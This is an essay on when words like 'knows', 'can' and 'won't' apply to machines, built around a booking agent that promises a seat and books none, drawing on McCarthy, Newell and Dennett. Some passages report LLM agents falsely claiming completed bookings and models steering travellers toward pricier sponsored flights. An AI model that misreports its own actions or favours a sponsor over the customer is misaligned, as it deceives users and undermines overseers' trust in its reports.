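# When a machine promises and then refuses to act: whether it knows, wants and can

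## The reservation program that could help and does not

People describe software with words they first used for each other. They say that a spreadsheet thinks a part number is a date, or that a website refuses a credit card. Philosophers and computer scientists call this ascription, which means saying that a system has a mental quality, such as knowing or wanting. The wording usually matters little because the listener understands what is meant. It matters more when one complaint contains several such words and someone has to decide which to take literally.

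Near the start of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked when a person might legitimately say of a machine that it knows he wants a reservation to Boston, and that "it can give it to me, but it won't". His reason was practical, since anyone who designs an intelligent program, or studies one from outside, needs to know when mental words (knows, believes) and volitional words (wants, intends, won't) apply to it. He held that applying these words is legitimate when they express the same information about the machine as about a person, and useful when they help someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He expected programs to need such words too. For example, a program that plans trips would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers.

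Later in the paper, McCarthy describes a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many people, that will not run a user's program. The system may believe that he doesn't want to run the program, that he has just run it, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs a resource that is currently unavailable. An engineer can often test these diagnoses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works internally. The Boston reservation problem likewise has one symptom and several possible causes.

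### Five claims that cannot all be true

Now add a promise to McCarthy's complaint. A traveller asks a booking program for a seat to Boston, the program answers "I'll book it", and no ticket comes. Call this the reservation case. A traveller who thinks it over may find each of the following plausible:

1. The program knows that the traveller wants a seat to Boston.
2. It can supply the seat.
3. It wants to supply the seat.
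4. Whatever knows what someone wants, can supply it and wants to supply it, with nothing stronger against, does supply it.
5. The program does not supply the seat.

Any four of these claims imply that the fifth is false, provided that "wants" means wants on balance. If it means only a mild leaning, all five can be true, as they are of a man who would like to help his neighbour move house but would rather stay in bed.

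The general claim about acting is a version of the principle of rationality, the assumption that a system does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy used this principle to grade ascriptions. The more of a machine's behaviour an observer can explain this way, the better the beliefs and goals the observer has ascribed. The principle is awkward to give up because an observer who drops it can still say that the program wants to book the seat, but can no longer use that want to predict anything, and it's hard to see what the observer is still claiming. McCarthy asked only that the behaviour be somewhat rational, however, and he noted that one mental quality can keep another from showing, as when a person thinks someone thick-headed but is too polite to say so. The principle also requires a belief about means. A program might have the traveller's request on record and a working booking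 command, yet have no information that this command produces tickets. This gap is small for a program with only one booking command, and the five claims don't address it.

McCarthy's own sentence contains no contradiction. It describes a machine that knows and can but does not act, and "won't" means that the machine doesn't want to. "Won't" can also be just a prediction, as when a driver says that the car won't start, but McCarthy was asking about volitional terms, and the complaint is weaker if the word is only a prediction. Given the principle of rationality, the sentence also serves as a diagnosis. If the program has the information and the means to issue a ticket and still doesn't, then it doesn't want to, or it wants something else more.

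The promise brings the conflict back, because "I'll book it" is evidence that the program wants to book the seat, which "won't" ruled out. One of McCarthy's criteria is that an observer should count a machine's assertions among its beliefs unless the observer ascribes to it a goal that involves lying. The traveller should therefore credit the program with either a belief that it will book the seat or a reason to deceive, and both are a lot to conclude from three words. But the criterion covers only sentences that an observer can interpret as assertions, questions or commands, and these words may be none of these. Between people a promise also creates a commitment to act, but the five claims conflict even if the promise is only evidence.

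### What a booking program consists of

A conventional booking program turns the request into fields, such as origin, destination, date and passenger. Code that a programmer wrote checks these fields against a table of seats and a list of rules and, if everything fits, sends the database a command to create a reservation. Separate code prints messages. If "I'll book it" appears on the screen, somebody wrote that message and chose where in the program to print it. Whether the booking command follows depends on the lines after it, which anyone with the source code can read.

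A language-model agent leaves most of these decisions to a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) builds an airline agent of this type and tests it on simulated customers. The model receives the conversation so far and a written policy in ordinary English. It also has tools, which are commands it can call by writing their names and details in a fixed format. The model can read and change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, but only through these tool calls. The customer can't see the database or the calls, only the messages.

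*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor test, makes the division between talking and doing explicit. On each turn, the policy lets the agent call a tool or write to the customer, but not both. An agent that writes "I'll book it" can therefore only make the booking on a later turn, which the model generates afresh from the conversation, the policy and whatever the tools have returned.

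Yao and colleagues count a run as a success only if the final database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced and the agent has told the customer the required facts, so a warm closing message alone is not enough. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which asks language models to build agents, includes the airline task's 50 cases and scores them the same way.

These parts matter because "it" in McCarthy's sentence could refer to several of them. The model on its own only outputs text. The database records the seats but never starts a sale. The model together with its tools can change the database, and in that system the traveller's request is text that the model receives again on every turn. A conventional program stores the request in labelled fields, where it is easy to locate.

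### Six causes of one missing ticket

Suppose, then, that the traveller reads "I'll book it" and no ticket arrives. At least six different things may have happened behind the same words:

1. Full flight: no seat exists.
2. Cut line: a seat exists and the program issues the booking command, but the command never reaches the database.
3. Misread request: the program took the traveller to want something else, for instance the seat only if the fare drops, and it is watching the fare.
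4. Rule: a seat exists and the command works, but an airline rule forbids the sale.
5. Rival goal: no rule forbids the sale, but the program favours another outcome, such as selling a dearer fare.
6. Empty promise: nothing in the program leads from the words to a booking.

The program could have checked whether the flight was full before answering. In the airline data of Barres and colleagues, the tools list the available seats for each cabin class, so an agent that promises a seat on a full flight has either skipped the check or ignored the result.

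The cut line resembles an earlier case from McCarthy's own house. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he wondered whether one of the thermostats mistakenly believed that something was too cold, but neither did. The downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. He added that a more advanced system would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded, and would report the failures. Present agents can often do this, since a tool call normally returns a result, but they don't always do so. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told its user that the booking was complete and that it had added both flights to the calendar, although it had never verified the booking confirmation.

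The policy in the test by Barres and colleagues guards against misreadings by requiring the agent to list the details of any change to the database and obtain an explicit yes before making it. A traveller who saw "book if the fare falls below $200" on such a list would object at once. Without that step, the traveller and the program can understand the request differently without the conversation showing it, because "I'll book it" fits both readings.

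The rule variant depends on a gap between what a command does and what the airline allows. The code enforces some restrictions. In the test of Yao and colleagues, for example, the tool returns an error if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other restrictions appear only in the policy text. Barres and colleagues tell the agent that it may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket and that it may cancel a booking only under certain conditions. Both times they warn it that the booking software does not check, so a forbidden cancellation would go through. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports an attempt to close this gap with a gate, a set of 16 prohibitions that a model compiled from the policy. The gate blocks forbidden calls to the six tools that change the database. The airline's rule stays the same, but the agent can make the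 forbidden change without the gate and arguably can't with it.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the rival goal directly, using flight booking. In the experiment, 23 language models acted as booking assistants with standing instructions to favour certain sponsoring airlines. The instructions were worded as a suggestion, so that each model's choices would reflect its default leaning and not just obedience. (A firm order would have been closer to the rule variant.) Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models recommended it 64% of the time to travellers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor, which looks more like weighing one thing against another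 than applying a fixed rule. In a further experiment, the traveller named the flight to book. Every model still brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always did.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the recommendation test on ten open-source models and found that they recommended the more expensive fare 46.9% of the time on average. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, so whatever leaning the models have is easy to remove. They also found three silent faults in their own reconstruction of the experiment, each of which had shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points, which is a reason to be cautious about any single figure. Neither team measured how often a model failed to book a ticket. A model that recommends the more expensive fare, or interrupts a purchase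 to mention it, has not yet failed to book, so we don't know how often the leaning would leave a traveller without a seat.

A programmer can easily build an empty promise into a conventional program by writing the line that prints "I'll book it" and leaving out the call that makes the booking. A language-model agent can make an empty promise even more easily. The agent promises in one turn, the traveller says thank you and leaves, and the turn that would have contained the booking command never comes. The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* uses "execution hallucinations" for a closely related case, in which an agent claims to have completed steps that it never performed.

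*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 recorded runs of the customer-service tests by models from eight families. In the airline tests, 393 of 1,797 runs failed. In 45% of those failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by saying it had updated a reservation when the database had no record of it. In another 38%, the agent admitted that it could not finish the task, transferred the customer to a human or stopped to ask whether to go ahead. The remaining 17% fit neither description. Across all the tests, the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked, when checking the database would have shown whether it had.

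These are claims about past actions ("your reservation has been updated"), not promises. A larger problem is that Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the closing message. A hand check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time, so the labels are a fairly reliable record of what the agents wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of why the ticket was missing. An agent whose command never reached the database, or one that booked the wrong flight and reported the booking, could get the same label as an agent that never issued a command.

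## When a mental term may be used of a machine

In all six variants the traveller reads the same three words and ends up without a ticket. Anyone who says that the program knew, or didn't want to act, needs a standard for when such words apply. McCarthy proposed two tests, legitimacy and usefulness, and a description can pass one but not the other. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he wrote that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines whose structure people know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure they know very incompletely. An engineer can legitimately say that a thermostat believes the room is cold, but gains little by it. Such terms are more useful to the traveller, who can't see the booking program's code and has few other words for what may have gone wrong.

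An ascription must also be informative. For McCarthy, it must distinguish the machine's present state from other states it might have been in, or from the state of another machine. "The program wants to help" meets this requirement only if the speaker would deny it for some state of the program.

He thought mental words were useful even to a programmer who has the program's complete listing. The programmer usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. The designer probably had beliefs and goals in mind, so someone repairing the program can often diagnose a false belief first and then read only enough code to find out how the program stores it. For example, an engineer who concludes that the program thinks a flight is full can go straight to the table of seats.

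### One quality at a time

McCarthy wrote that present machines have "rather varied little minds", each with only a few mental qualities, which differ from machine to machine. He declined to ask whether a machine has a mind, and he refused to answer the objection that a machine must also do some further thing before anyone may speak of its mental qualities. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) gives a practical reason for this approach. If people define a mind by most of the qualities of the human one, they will conclude that machines have no minds, and they will then lose the help of all they already know about predicting each other.

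He was willing to ascribe some mental qualities even to a simple machine, but tried to set strict criteria for each one. Under this policy, a booking program may know what the traveller wants without being conscious or having a sense of humour. Each word in the complaint (knows, can, won't) needs its own evidence.

McCarthy acknowledged that this policy has a limit, because some qualities, including beliefs and goals, must be defined together. An observer can decide whether the program knows about the request without considering whether it has a sense of humour. Ignoring what the program wants is harder, because the evidence for what a system knows is largely what it does, and what it does depends on what it wants.

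### How to criticise a set of beliefs

McCarthy's definition of belief is easiest to follow with a thermostat in view. His turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. Let *s* be a state of the machine and *p* a sentence, and let B(*s*, *p*) mean that the machine believes *p* when it is in state *s*. For the thermostat an observer can write out B in full:

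| State of the thermostat | Sentence it believes |
|---|---|
| Reads a degree or more below the setting | The room is too cold |
| Reads within a degree of the setting | The room is OK |
| Reads a degree or more above the setting | The room is too hot |

The observer also ascribes one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK. The observer doesn't ascribe to it any opinion on whether the heat is on, or any knowledge that it is a thermostat. The sentences that express these ascriptions are in the observer's language, and nothing inside the device has to resemble them.

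McCarthy called this B a first-order structural definition. It is structural because it ties belief to the machine's state, and it works for a machine whose structure the observer knows. He thought nobody could give a general version that works for any machine *M* in any world *W*. He therefore gave a second-order definition, written β(*W*, *M*, B), which is a condition on B itself. It holds when B is a good account of belief for that machine in that world. B is good if it agrees with people's ideas of what the machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false.

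Nobody can calculate B from β. An observer proposes a B and uses β to criticise it, and several proposals may pass, or none. McCarthy therefore counted a machine as believing something only where all the reasonably good proposals agree:

*M* believes *p* in state *s* if and only if B(*s*, *p*) holds for every B that satisfies β(*W*, *M*, B).

Suppose an observer has seen only the traveller's conversation. On one proposed B, the program believes that the traveller wants a seat now. On another, which fits the misread request, it believes that the traveller wants a seat only if the fare drops. If both are reasonably good, the observer can't yet say that the program holds either belief, but can say that it believes the traveller is interested in Boston.

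McCarthy's criteria for a good B are deliberately loose. The beliefs should include their own obvious consequences, so a program that believes the traveller must arrive by Friday should also believe that a Saturday flight is too late. They should change in a reasonable way and not too fast, with new beliefs coming from earlier ones, messages or observations. When the traveller types a new date, the program should update its belief about the date but keep its belief about the destination. Beliefs should also be as consistent as possible, although McCarthy expected that observers would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to people and machines.

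McCarthy treats goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...", which lets the observer apply the principle of rationality. Under his criterion of sincerity, a machine's assertions count as beliefs unless one of its goals involves lying. As part of the same criterion, he wanted the ascribed goals to explain why the machine communicates at all. A goal of keeping customers informed would explain "I'll book it", and so would a goal of stopping them from buying elsewhere. A B that gives no reason for the message is worse than one that ascribes either goal. An observer may also need to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own state, such as McCarthy's example of a belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston.

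The last criterion is economy. If a proposal accounts for the same outputs and changes of state without some of its beliefs, McCarthy preferred to leave those beliefs out. This criterion rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone. He also preferred a proposal that fits a family of machines to one that fits a single machine.

The thermostat does well on these criteria. Its beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that serves its goal. It doesn't reason and only sends commands, so sincerity doesn't apply. McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat had only a modest benefit, but across all possible thermostats the three beliefs stay the same while the mechanisms for measuring temperature differ. An observer who worries about faulty thermometers might separate beliefs about what the temperature is from beliefs about what it should be.

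In the 1983 draft, McCarthy compared the thermostat to the number one. Nobody would invent numbers if every collection had one member, but arithmetic still needs the number one. In this comparison, a stone would be zero. Complexity is not the criterion, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is more complicated than a thermostat.

Loose criteria would be a serious defect if they allowed very different sets of beliefs to be ascribed to the same machine. McCarthy doubted that this would happen with systems of practical interest, and compared the problem to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker looks for a cipher that turns the text into a plausible message. She never proves that her solution is the only one, but a second almost never turns up unless the text is very short. A promise and a missing ticket are, like a very short text, too little evidence to settle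 on one interpretation, and all six variants fit them. To narrow them down, an observer needs to see what the program does with another flight, another fare or another traveller.

McCarthy's other reason was that if rival mental ascriptions were often equally good, people would notice hopeless ambiguities in what they say about their acquaintances. This is weaker support, at least for language models, because people have watched their acquaintances for years and share most of their needs, which must rule out many odd readings before anyone thinks of them.

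### Why inaction doesn't settle the matter

Behavioural definitions, which seem simpler, define a quality by what the system does, or is disposed to do, in given circumstances. McCarthy respected their caution but thought them awkward for mental qualities, because one quality can stop another from showing, as when politeness hides a low opinion.

The reservation case shows this difficulty. Suppose someone defines "the program knows that the traveller wants a seat" as "the program books a seat when the traveller asks". In the rule and rival-goal variants the program doesn't book, so by definition it doesn't know, and McCarthy's complaint becomes a misuse of the word "knows". The natural fix is to add "unless a rule forbids the sale or the program wants something else more". But then the definition of knowing includes wanting, and a behavioural definition of wanting will need to mention what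 the program knows. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes this circle between beliefs and desires as well known. For example, a man's standing under a tree is evidence that he thinks it's raining if he wants to stay dry.

With a structural definition, an observer can look for a belief in the machine's internal state, even when the machine doesn't act on it. A conventional booking program stores "Boston" in the destination field whether or not a sale follows. For the same reason, McCarthy could say that a thermostat still knows the room is cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace.

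He also argued that a belief must be different from the behaviour it is meant to produce. Programmers build beliefs into a program to produce some behaviour, but they could often have produced it by other means, and sometimes it fails to appear. He also imagined a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer. The behaviourist would get nowhere by defining each quality in terms of behaviour, but would make progress by guessing at a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure all at once, and then comparing the predictions with experiment.

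The structural approach is harder to apply to language-model agents. Engineers can copy every number in a model but can't work out from those numbers most of what it believes, so in practice they rely heavily on behaviour. McCarthy's approach permits this as long as they treat behaviour as evidence for a belief and don't define the belief by it.

### Newell's knowledge level and Dennett's stance

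Two other accounts are based on rationality. In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, started from the fact that engineers describe one computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic and programs. They can work at each level without thinking about the others, and can also explain each in terms of the one below. Newell proposed a further level above the program. A system at this level is an agent that has goals, knowledge and a body that can perform actions. Its one law of behaviour is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

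Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. No single structure in the machine is the knowledge. The program's data and processes together let it act as if it had the knowledge, so a table of flights would not be enough without a process to read it.

Here, "select" means to make an action a candidate, which the agent can perform only if its body and surroundings allow. In the cut-line variant, the program selects the booking but can't make it because the line is cut, though its knowledge and goals may be unchanged. One of Newell's examples of everyday talk at this level is close to the reservation case. Someone knows where the restaurant is and has said she will come, but she hasn't arrived. The speaker is puzzled because, given the knowledge and goals he or she ascribes to her, she should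 be there.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances a person might take to predict a chess computer's moves. A person taking the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. A person taking the design stance assumes that each part works as designed, as a programmer does when following the code. A person taking the intentional stance ascribes information and goals to the machine and works out the most reasonable move. Dennett chose chess because the physical and design stances were impractical for an opponent even against the programs of 1971. The same person can take the intentional stance to play the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

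Dennett claimed that people can predict the chess computer by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them, and he thought the choice of stance was a practical one. On this account, as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out, any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Newell agreed about the role of rationality but held that his knowledge level exists in the machine as much as circuits do, and that his hypothesis could be wrong.

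McCarthy thought that his view was very close to Dennett's, but that he paid more attention to which mental qualities a particular machine has. He suspected that Dennett credited chess programs with too much. He said that their beliefs were nearly always about the position on the board, and that they believed almost no general truths about chess. In separate comments, McCarthy (1979) wondered whether Dennett's justification for mental concepts was "overly pragmatist" and asked for more analysis of how a physical system represents a belief.

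### What has to change when no ticket comes

Suppose a seat exists and the booking command works, but the program doesn't issue the command. The observer had assumed that the program knows about the request, knows that the command will supply the seat, and has the goal of supplying it. Given these assumptions, Newell's principle predicts that the program will issue the command. Because Newell defines knowledge by this principle, the observer would normally change the knowledge or goals ascribed to the program.

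In the rule variant, the observer can also ascribe to the machine knowledge of the rule and a goal of obeying it. Newell's method for two goals is to list the actions that serve each and keep those that serve both. Booking the seat would serve the traveller, and declining or passing the traveller to a human would obey the rule, but no action does both. The method therefore selects no action until the observer also ascribes a preference for obeying rules over pleasing travellers.

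If the traveller will take any seat to Boston, either flight meets the request, but only the expensive one also serves the rival goal of raising the airline's profit. The program should therefore book the expensive flight. On this analysis, such a goal leaves the traveller without a ticket only when the traveller insists on the cheap flight. It also gives the program a reason to first steer the customer towards the expensive flight, as most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested did with sponsored fares.

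Dennett's version has separate places for goals and constraints. In chess, checkmate is a goal and the rules are constraints, so an airline's rule would naturally be a constraint and the more expensive fare a goal with a certain weight. McCarthy could express the rule as the beliefs that the airline forbids this sale and that it would be good to make no forbidden sales, and the goal as the belief that it would be good to sell the more expensive seat. Much of this is a choice of notation. The important difference between the variants is what the program would do next. A program that follows a rule against the sale should refuse at any price, while one that favours expensive fares should sell as soon as the traveller agrees to pay more.

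Dennett also described the order in which people make such revisions. When a prediction fails, they first suppose that the other party lacked some information (he didn't hear, he doesn't know English) or weighs his goals differently. They doubt that he is rational only later, and in extreme cases they give up the intentional stance and fall back on known patterns of response. This order is sensible when dealing with people, most of whom are fairly rational, but it can mislead with software. A traveller who follows it will assume that a program is ignorant, and then that it has motives, when a programmer has left out a line of code.

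Some conflicts between goals can't be resolved in terms of what an agent knows and wants. Newell recalled Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. A complete account of what the princess knows and wants would not reveal which door she chose. Newell accepted this and called the knowledge level radically incomplete. A program may be in the same position if it is instructed to please the customer and to protect the airline's revenue, but not told which matters more. An investigator would then have to look in the program itself for the cause of its behaviour.

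### Hidden goals and the charge of vacuity

None of the three gave a number for how often a program can fail to book before an observer should stop saying that it wants to. A count would probably be the wrong measure, since a hundred failures caused by one broken cable are no evidence about what the program wants.

McCarthy's criterion of economy is a better test. The observer compares an account of the program that includes the goal of supplying the seat with one that leaves it out. If the program searches for flights, asks for the passenger's name, tries again after an error and books once the airline lifts the rule, the account without the goal leaves all of this unexplained. The observer should then keep the goal, even if the program has often failed to supply a ticket. If the program prints "I'll book it" and does nothing else, the goal explains nothing that the printing instruction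 doesn't, and the observer should drop it. When McCarthy returned in 1983 to the computer that won't run a user's job, his list of mental explanations this time ended with the plain possibility that the computer might have a bug.

All three accounts face the objection that an observer can invent goals to make any record of behaviour rational. If the program doesn't book on Monday, the observer can say it wanted to protect revenue. If it doesn't book an expensive seat on Tuesday, the observer can say it wanted to save seats for regular customers. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist psychologist, made a similar charge against mental explanation in general. Dennett reports it with a comparison to the doctor in Molière who ascribes a sleep-inducing power to a sleeping powder, an explanation that fits every case because it adds nothing to the description.

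Dennett replied by predicting that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He based this on ascribing to them knowledge and a wish to answer correctly, while allowing for a few who mishear or are deliberately uncooperative, and anyone can test it. But he conceded to Skinner that the success of such predictions doesn't confirm any particular picture of how the system works inside, and that the theory is empty as psychology because it assumes the rationality that psychology should explain.

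The reply works for the booking program only if the observer commits to the goal before seeing the next case. "It wants to protect revenue" implies that the program will sell the expensive seat on Tuesday. If it doesn't, the ascription has failed. An observer who adds a new goal after every failure soon has as many added goals as failures, which makes the explanation uneconomical. Newell made a similar point about theories that give an agent a complete set of preferences over every possible situation. These theories seem to determine all the agent's behaviour, but they specify each choice directly instead of connecting actions to goals through what the agent knows, which he said "abandons the enterprise".

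Newell also considered whether calling his level an approximation was a "general purpose dodge" that would excuse any failure. He answered that there is a second description below that level, of the program and its processes. So an observer who says that the program wanted to book but something interfered can look for the interference, for instance in the record of commands.

In notes on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*, McCarthy (1990) says that prediction is not quite enough, because people also want to make general claims, such as that nothing they say will convince a certain man that 2 + 2 = 5. "It won't" is often such a claim, meaning that the program will refuse however the traveller asks.

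The notes also discuss a frog that snaps at a lead pellet. An observer can say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly, or that it eats dark objects and made no mistake. McCarthy allowed both readings, but thought the second explains less about the frog than saying that it wants to satisfy its hunger. Similarly, saying that the machine wants not to book fits every missing ticket but doesn't explain why it searches and retries.

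Simplicity won't always decide between two explanations. McCarthy's precise version compares a set of beliefs only with a larger set that contains it, so it can't rank a hidden rule against a hidden rival goal when neither includes the other. An observer then has to find a case where the two predict different behaviour. Maier and colleagues happened to find one for the models' tendency to favour expensive fares, which almost vanished when the user first asked for a neutral table. This counts against a general goal of selling the more expensive flight, since a program with that goal should have pursued it after showing the table too. A defender could add a second goal of staying neutral once a user has asked for neutrality. That addition is reasonable if it also predicts what the models do when users ask for neutrality in other ways; otherwise it only restates the result.

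## What it means to say that the system can do it

According to McCarthy's complaint, the program can supply the reservation. A traveller might defend this claim by pointing out that the flight has empty seats, or that the program booked a seat for someone else an hour ago. The empty seats are a fact about the program's surroundings, while the earlier booking is evidence about the program itself, and each matches a different definition of "can". A system has ability by position if some sequence of its outputs would bring about the result, regardless of what it will actually output. It has ability by trying if its attempts would reliably succeed. The definitions usually agree, but they can differ when a system never tries.

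### Cutting the output lines

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by comparing the results of the different actions it can take. Because such a program is deterministic, only one of those actions will ever happen, so they needed a sense of "can" in which the program still has alternatives.

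They treated the world as a set of connected automata. An automaton is a simple machine that is always in one of a number of states. At each tick of a clock it moves to a new state, which depends on its present state and the signals it receives. One automaton might stand for a person and another for the room. Nothing is random, so if no signals come in from outside the system, the starting states determine everything that happens afterwards.

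To find out what one automaton, *p*, can do, an observer disconnects the lines that carry its signals to the others and replaces them with lines from outside. The observer may then send any signals at all, while the rest of the system works as before. Let *s* be the situation at the start and π a condition, such as "the traveller has a ticket to Boston". Then:

can(*p*, π, *s*) is true if some sequence of signals on the new lines would eventually bring about π.

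The inner workings of *p*, which determine what it will really do, play no part in this.

In a paper on free will for robots, McCarthy (2000) works through an example with three automata, whose states and signals are all whole numbers. Here *a*₁ is the state of automaton 1 and *s*₁ is the signal it sends, and likewise for the other two.

| Equation | In words |
|---|---|
| *a*₁(*t*+1) = *a*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) | Automaton 1 adds automaton 2's signal to its own state |
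| *a*₂(*t*+1) = *a*₂(*t*) + *s*₁(*t*) + 2*s*₃(*t*) | Automaton 2 adds automaton 1's signal and twice automaton 3's |
| *a*₃(*t*+1) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, otherwise *a*₃(*t*) + 1 | Automaton 3 stays at 0 if it is at 0, and otherwise counts up |
| *s*₁(*t*) = 2 if *a*₁(*t*) = 0, otherwise 1 | Automaton 1 sends 2 from state 0, and 1 from any other state |
| *s*₂(*t*) = 1 | Automaton 2 always sends 1 |
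| *s*₃(*t*) = 0 if *a*₃(*t*) = 0, otherwise 1 | Automaton 3 sends 0 from state 0, and 1 from any other state |

All three automata start in state 0. If nobody interferes, automaton 1 first sends a 2, so automaton 2 goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1.

Suppose we cut automaton 1's line and send a 1 at the first tick instead. Automaton 2 moves to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Automaton 1 can therefore put automaton 2 in state 1, because a signal of 1 on its line would have that effect. But it won't, because in state 0 it sends a 2.

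If automaton 3's line is cut instead and automaton 1 stays connected, automaton 1 still sends its 2, so automaton 2 moves to 2 + 2*s*₃, which is 2 if the observer sends a 0 and 4 if the observer sends a 1. After that its state only grows, so automaton 3 cannot put automaton 2 in state 1, whatever it sends. McCarthy's note on this step has automaton 2 reaching state 1, but his equations give at least 2. Automaton 2 can't put itself in state 1 either, since its signals go only to automaton 1, which sends the first 2 regardless.

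The "won't" in this example is only a prediction, because automaton 1 has no preferences. The example also shows that an ability can expire, since one tick later automaton 2 is in state 2 and automaton 1 has lost its chance. Similarly, a booking program that could have supplied the last seat at noon may be unable to do so an hour later. McCarthy wanted robots to be able to represent and learn from facts like "Yesterday I could have made my reservation and got a cheap fare."

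He and Hayes defended the definition by considering a program that is still computing what to do. Such a program would be reasonable to treat as open any result that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. If it counted only the outputs it was going to produce, it would have no alternatives to compare. They thought that people reason the same way, and that the definition matches everyday "can" in many cases, though only as a first approximation.

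A booking program also receives inputs from outside, since other customers buy seats and airlines change their schedules. McCarthy and Hayes gave two ways to allow for this. The first requires a single sequence of outputs that achieves the goal whatever inputs arrive, which would mean booking a seat without checking which ones are free. The second lets the outputs depend on the inputs, so a program can book a seat if some program in its place would do so whatever the inputs. In 1969 they didn't know which to prefer, and McCarthy later expected both to be useful. The second is closer to what people mean when they say a travel agent can find them a seat. Taken literally, it is still too strict, because the possible inputs include news that the airline has gone bankrupt. Anyone who uses it therefore has to say which inputs count.

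### Where to make the cut

In either version, what a system can do depends on its place in the world. McCarthy's political example is East Germany, which denied its citizens choices but not the sort of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. The definition gives an odder result for a machine. A switched-off booking computer can still supply the ticket if its line to the database is intact, because the right signals on that line would create a reservation.

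McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this was counter-intuitive. They answered that a person consists of several automata, and an observer can cut between any two of them. A cut at the joints works for asking whether a man can fit through a hole. But it also implies that he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would get him over it. If the observer cuts further in, where nerve impulses pass from the spinal cord to the muscles, the man is limited by the strength of his muscles and can no longer jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never been on one, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

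McCarthy and Hayes thought that the closest match to the everyday meaning of "can" might come from separating an imagined organ of will from the rest of the person. This organ makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which holds the knowledge. With this division, a man who doesn't know the President's private telephone number can't dial it, because no decision of his would produce the right digits. If someone reads out the digits and asks whether he can dial that number, the answer is yes. McCarthy later wrote that the organ of will has no precise definition and presumably matches no specific part of the brain, but that it might be a useful approximation.

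Even this cut doesn't explain why a parent says she can't leave without saying goodbye, because it would hurt the child's feelings. An observer could cut still further in, but under the narrowest possible notion people could do only what they actually do, and the word "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that nobody should look for a single best notion, and that people sometimes use two in one sentence.

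McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a narrower use of "can". Before choosing, people often discard the options with obviously bad consequences and say they can do only those that remain. When asked about a discarded option, they may answer, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". An airline agent that says it can't cancel a basic economy ticket may be using the word in this narrower sense. The software would carry out the cancellation, but the policy has removed it from the options the agent considers.

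An observer must also decide what counts as one automaton. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. The first sees several people, while the second groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another, and so would give different answers about what each part can do. The first Martian can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that after the meeting the heads will stop interacting with each other but each will stay with its body. McCarthy and Hayes support this view with a counting argument. Of all the automata with a given number of states, only a few split into two parts that exchange few different signals, so one that does is very unlikely to split equally well in a quite different way. They conclude that the ordinary division of the world into people and things, and the abilities defined by it,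 almost certainly have a preferred status.

This criterion works well for the parts of a booking agent outside the model, because engineers build software from parts that exchange short messages. The model and the tools communicate only through tool calls and their results, which is a good reason to treat them as two automata. The criterion is less helpful inside the model, where each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next and no single connection carries only the decision.

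### A language model can write anything

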